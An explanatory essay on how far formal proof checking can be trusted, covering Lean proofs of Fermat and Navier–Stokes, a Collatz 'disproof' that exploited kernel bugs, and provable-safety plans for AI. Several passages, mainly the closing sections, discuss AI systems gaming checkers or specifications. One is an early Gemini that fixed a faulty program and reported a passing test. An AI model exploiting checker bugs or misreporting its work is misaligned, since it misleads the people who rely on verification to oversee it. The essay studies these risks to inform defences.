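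The most famous case is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles another year to fix. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof that its model Claude had written in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib, and contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. It uses only the three standard axioms, and a separate tool confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches Mathlib's.

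This project is a less informative audit of the literature than its size suggests. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) explains that Claude's agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, not the modern proof that Kevin Buzzard had been formalising. The agents also proved several deep theorems only in the special cases the argument needs, so they could have missed a flaw in the general version of one of them. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Justin Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the original papers. He found differences in scope and definitions, but none that established an error in the papers or in Lean.

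Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the project caught false statements, but they were the agents' own. On the last day, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Nobody had yet tried to prove the lemma, and the kernel should reject any attempted proof of a false lemma.

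In all these cases the main result survived, perhaps after repairs, as Gwern would predict. But people choose to formalise theorems they consider important and probably true, often ones that experts have studied for years. Formalisers also repair mistakes as they go, so the finished code shows that the theorem is true but not how many steps of the original proof were wrong, unless somebody keeps a record, as the Kepler team did. Formalisation is therefore better at ruling out type II errors, where the theorem is false, than at counting type I errors, where the theorem is true but the proof is wrong.

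A less selective audit may soon be practical. Hales reports that in May 2026 a group at Meta used AI to formalise a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks. In September Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code. A project on that scale could provide the random sample needed to test Gwern's claim, if it also recorded which published proofs failed.

### Proving the wrong statement

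Buzzard gives a two-line example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because Lean requires a statement only to be well formed, not to be true.

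This slip is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement as long as the kernel works. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would hold trivially, and the kernel would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's equation.

An expert can spot such a mistake in a two-line specification, but some specifications are far longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This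 inference is reasonable because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false. But the proof gives less protection against a definition that makes the theorem too weak.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026 shows that a paper's Lean code may not cover its main theorem. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He also writes that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

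Buzzard's figures are slightly inconsistent, because 290 is 40% of 722, not 45%. Adding the 38 to the 290 would give 328, which is 45%, but his wording includes the 38 in the 290. On either reading, the code leaves out the main theorem in roughly one case in eight.

A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. If three of the 722 papers were retracted at random, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them had code. If the three papers shared a single mistake, the evidence is even weaker.

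*The Footprint Moved*, a much smaller audit by the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's tests to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. All the overclaiming was in the prose, which kernels don't check. The audit covered only one website, so it is weak evidence of where problems tend to be elsewhere.

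### A checked theorem with a different written proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of blow-up for a fluid with an outside force acting on it, along with a Lean version. Joseph Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the result seems eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. A proof assistant can't determine whether a theorem answers the question mathematicians cared about.

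Another dispute concerns the paper that OpenAI wrote for human readers. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They object that the code does not verify the written argument, because the two proofs differ.

They illustrate the problem using the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the statement, so someone who saw just the result could easily conclude that the original argument was correct.

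In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different methods to derive different bounds on a term involving the pressure.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and these examples do not show that it is wrong. The code proves the final theorem using the weaker estimate, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger one. A mathematician can safely cite the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the m + 4 estimate has to check it in the ordinary way. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result concerns the worst case, so it is little help in estimating how often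 AI mistranslates real papers.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

Even when the statement is right, the checker may be wrong. Hales offers some reassurance about Lean's underlying logic, a version of type theory, which is less familiar to most mathematicians than set theory. He cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates set theory into a type theory closely related to Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory, which few mathematicians expect. But the kernel, the program that implements Lean's logic, may still have bugs.

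The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no "sorry" and that Lean accepted. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the disproof gave no evidence about the conjecture. De Moura's team posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

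De Moura traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel omitted a check on one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, and the disproof relied on both omissions. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but an out-of-date version accepted the disproof.

Like two safety arguments, two checkers are much safer than one if they fail independently. Independence is a fair assumption for honest mistakes, which are unlikely to hit a rare bug in one program, let alone two, but not for a proof that someone has built to get past both. Such a proof can succeed whenever both programs have a usable gap at the same time, however rarely each bug affects ordinary work. De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same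 bug as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the kernel's design.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works as long as people use current versions, because it took two bugs to defeat it. Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura gave a partial answer: Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda had caught all the further mistakes they found and fixed. This shows that nanoda would have stopped proofs that exploited those mistakes, but they were found in a deliberate search, so it is not a case of nanoda exposing a false theorem in normal use.

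Paulson's main complaint is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds recursive functions and similar constructions from a few basic principles outside its kernel, where a programming mistake cannot create a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for some of these constructions, and the Collatz bug was in that code. But a small kernel does not protect everything around it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Marc Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault elsewhere in Lean that made a nonsensical proof appear to have been checked.

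### Kernels with proofs of their own

The bug hunt continued in August, and de Moura published a second post-mortem on the 24th. In October, he announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which shows that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent, the checking algorithm cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers.

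The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in con-leche could go unnoticed only if the proof also exploited a bug in the official kernel. The proof does not cover the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same faults, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

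AI made people want more protection against bugs in proof checkers. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that checking proofs with several programs served Lean well for years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people also feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked. When the Riemann hypothesis proof appeared in November, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche.

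The size of formal proofs is now a practical limit on checking them. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and says that the current approach to external checking does not scale that far. Extra kernels also can't catch a wrong specification, because they all check the same formal statement. If that statement differs from what its author meant, they will all accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

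## Formal guarantees for AI systems

Gwern's essay is about mathematics and rare disasters, but others have applied its argument to AI, where some researchers want a proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it. Luke Muehlhauser cited the essay in an October 2013 article for MIRI, a research institute that works on the safety of advanced AI. He took his main examples from cryptography, where people had been calling systems "provably secure" for decades.

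### Provable security as a precedent

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to break his encryption system could also efficiently factor a large number n. Cryptographers assume that factoring takes far too long when n is big enough, but nobody has proved it. Rabin's theorem therefore proves that the system is secure if factoring is hard.

The theorem also covers only the kind of attacker Rabin described. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking its user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. In 1998 Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA, another encryption system, by studying the error messages returned after failed attacks. Security proofs also usually ignore the power a computer draws while it encrypts, which attackers can measure.

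Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error. In Gwern's terms this was a type II error, because the theorem was also false.

These failures match the three places where Ord and colleagues say an argument can go wrong. The hardness of factoring is part of the theory (the background knowledge), the description of the attacker is part of the model (the theory's application to the case), and the OMS error was in the calculation (the working).

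Muehlhauser expected AI to be harder than cryptography because defining "friendly" behaviour is partly a philosophical problem. He concluded that a proof gives more confidence in a system than people could otherwise have, but never a guarantee. He wrote that a friendly AI without a proof "definitely won't work", but gave no argument for that.

### The case for proofs from untrusted AI

Each of the 30 or so steps in the collider argument added some risk of error. In a 2005 message that Muehlhauser quotes, however, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten if the underlying logic is consistent. An informal argument of ten thousand steps, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

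*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its plan for AI safety on this advantage. (Max Tegmark also found the flaw in the collider argument, with Nick Bostrom.) People decide on a specification, with help from AI. An AI system that nobody has to trust then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A simple checker verifies the proof before the program runs. One checker for the formal language MetaMath is only 300 lines of Python. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s, but writing the proofs was usually too much work for people. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to find the proofs, while checking them would remain easy.

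They would eventually build the check into hardware, so that a powerful chip could not run a program without a suitable proof, and a DNA synthesiser could not make a molecule without a proof that it was safe. They expect most of the programs to be ordinary code, which AI would produce from what a neural network has learned, because they consider the inner workings of the networks themselves too messy to verify.

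Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI, however intelligent, "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". This holds for a consistent logic, but a proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Lean's kernel, for example, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. Even so, getting a small checker right is much easier than establishing that a powerful AI system is trustworthy. That is a good reason to want proofs from such a system, if someone can state what it should prove.

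### ARIA's programme

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) argued that AI systems may exploit situations beyond human experience, so tests will not be reliable enough to certify them. Even Go programs far stronger than any human have surprising weaknesses. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded his programme, Safeguarded AI, which set out to combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that a system meets the specification within the model. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

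The original plan was to demonstrate this in areas such as supply chains and energy grids, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. AI then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she sets out the programme's new thesis and adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

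In August 2026 ARIA moved the research area that Dalrymple had defined into another, called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The agency says the area's remit continues in full and no active funding was affected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million, including £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. It is due to end in late 2027. The programme's immediate aim is now narrower than its original one, and it will mostly test whether AI can help prove software secure. It could succeed at this without showing that anyone can prove a powerful AI system safe.

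### Proofs about models of the world

Critics of these plans point out that a theorem is about mathematical objects, and someone still has to connect those objects to the world. In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. If an engineer had wanted to prove in advance that the ship would not lose power, a proof from basic physics would have been hopelessly complicated, and a proof from a circuit diagram would have been trivial because the power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. No level of detail in between is obviously right. On this view, people will at best get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods.

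Defenders reply that engineers already live with this problem, and bridges seldom fall down. Engineers have design rules and know roughly when the rules apply. A proof assistant could verify that a design follows them, so a buyer would not have to trust the designer. As Tegmark and Omohundro stress, anyone can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it. This would be a real gain, but the proof would guarantee only that the design follows the rules. The rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and an engineer who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that obeyed every rule.

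Proofs are most useful against attackers when a system can be modelled almost completely, as some software can. A proof can cover every possible input, not just those somebody tested, and so rule out a whole class of attacks. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites an American military programme whose formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But the call deliberately excludes deception of users, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and information leaked through physical effects such as power consumption. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, which would leave most of the cost outside what such proofs address.

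Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a broader criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the property people want, the specification of what a system does, the implementation, and reality, with a gap between each and the next. For example, an encryption program should keep its key secret. Its code could perfectly match a specification of the permitted outputs while the chip still leaked the key through its power consumption. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

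Hatfield-Dodds's best example is DNA synthesis, where he says that proving a molecule safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple had noted in 2023 that formal methods were becoming applicable to networks of more than 100 million parameters, but such networks are still more than ten times smaller than that language model. Replacing networks with verified code would avoid the difficulty, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete at the tasks machine learning does best. He still wants formal verification to be one of several safety methods.

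The two sides disagree less about software than about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as requiring valid credentials to access a computer. Nobody can yet write a comparable definition of safe DNA. But even the credentials requirement wouldn't stop a thief with a stolen password, because the password is still valid.

### What better checking can and cannot improve

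The formula that Ord and colleagues use for risk reports also applies to a guarantee about an AI system. The theory is the science behind the world model. The model is everything specific to the case: the world model itself, the specification, and the assumptions about the hardware and software the system runs on. The calculation is the proof and its check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats the soundness of a proof and the match between the verified model and the real system as separate matters to examine.

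Suppose, purely for illustration, that the theory is certainly adequate, the model is inadequate one time in a hundred, and the proof check fails one time in a million. The probability that the guarantee fails is then

1 − 0.99 × 0.999999 = 0.01000099

or just over 1%. With a perfect checker it would be exactly 1%, an improvement of about one part in ten thousand. Halving the chance of an inadequate model would nearly halve the total.

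Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, points out that any checker needs another checker to verify it, and so on without end, so confidence can grow but never reach certainty. Extra kernels are still worth having where the specification is simple and well understood. In the example, however, adding more checkers would add little confidence until the model was thousands of times more reliable.

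A failed guarantee need not lead to a disaster. Suppose a proof puts the probability of serious harm below one in a billion, but there is a one in 100 chance that the guarantee fails. If harm followed in one in a thousand failures, the risk from failures would be about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated limit. But a capable system searching for ways to reach its goal might find exactly the situations where the proof's model is wrong. If harm followed in half of the failures, the risk would be one in 200. Both rates of harm are invented, and nobody has measured either. The example only shows that the same gap in a model can be much more dangerous when something is searching for it.

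### A verified program with two bugs

Verification used to take too much work for most software. According to ARIA, the proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* cites the project as a reason for ARIA's new investment and notes that the AI had no special training in theorem proving.

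One of lean-zip's main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. This is useful, but it would also be true of a program that left every file unchanged. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, not files that an attacker writes by hand. Other theorems about lean-zip cover more of the compression method.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later exposed the contradiction behind the Collatz disproof, tested the program and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me. He removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then asked the agent to look for faults. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 programs that fed altered or malformed files to the code, completing more than 105 million runs. It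 found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. But it kept the total in a 64-bit number, which returns to zero on reaching 2⁶⁴. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1,

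n + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23

so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and a program could then write past the end of them. Lean's release of 14 April fixed this bug.

One bug was in the archive reader, which the proofs did not cover, and the other was in the runtime, which they assumed worked as intended. Neither was a calculation error. Gopinathan compares this with a 2011 study of the verified compiler CompCert, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations. Both cases suggest that verification works very well for the parts of a program it covers. They can't show how large the risk usually is in the other parts, because testers find only some of the bugs and two programs are a small sample.

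### When a system searches for anything a checker accepts

Gwern's reassuring finding that flawed proofs mostly have true conclusions probably depends on mathematicians' good sense in choosing what to prove. Sandberg doubts that this sense extends beyond mathematics. An AI system rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof may have no comparable preference for true statements. Whether it develops one will depend on its training. Nobody has measured how often flawed proofs of this kind have true conclusions, so any conclusions drawn from this difference between AI systems and mathematicians are mostly inference.

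Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million bad proofs. A mathematician who submits ten in a career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one accepted. If an AI system submits three million, the chance is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This treats the attempts as independent random draws. A system that learned from its failures could need far fewer attempts, while one that kept repeating the same mistake might never succeed.

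The accepted proofs would also have a different kind of flaw from a mathematician's mistakes, which other people can often repair. A proof that exploits a contradiction in the checker works equally well for any statement, so the share of false conclusions among such proofs would be the share of false statements that the system tried to prove.

Proof assistants have many possible weaknesses. In January 2026 the public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, listed 83 reports of proofs of a contradiction, nine of them unresolved. A third, ACL2, has a setting that makes users responsible for keeping the logic sound, and with it they can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. In Lean, the list of axioms exposes some tricks but not all. Ilunga explains that his nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem added an extra axiom to the list, which indicated that it relied on Lean's compiler as well as its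 kernel. But Openwall (2026) describes a way to exploit the kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof that leaves the list empty, and warns that a malicious software package could pass false results on to other projects.

An AI system can also get a proof accepted by changing what is being proved, even if the checker has no bugs. Programmers once gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported a pass. This was an ordinary test, not a formal proof, and nothing suggests that Gemini meant to deceive anyone. But the same substitution in a formal project would produce a valid proof about the wrong program.

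Dalrymple argues in his interview with ARIA that a trusted kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Cheating the kernel has been shown to be possible, but Breitner had not seen an agent try it unprompted. As developers fix more kernel bugs, the specification will probably become easier to exploit than the kernel.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that a computer check the proof and a person check the statement. He warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. This works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. A description of what an AI system may do to a power grid would be much longer, and people would probably want AI to help write it. ARIA's call for proposals says that using AI for speed "does not require trust in AI", which is a fair claim about finding proofs.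 Ammann is more cautious about the work as a whole, and writes that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. She wants tools that show people counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification, and monitors that check whether a running system's observations still fit the world model.

In its cybersecurity call, ARIA also concedes that a specification may be incomplete, that the assumed threats may omit real attacks, and that trusted components may not behave as expected. Teams are to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a system. An independent team that has watched the whole process then gets a week to try to break it.
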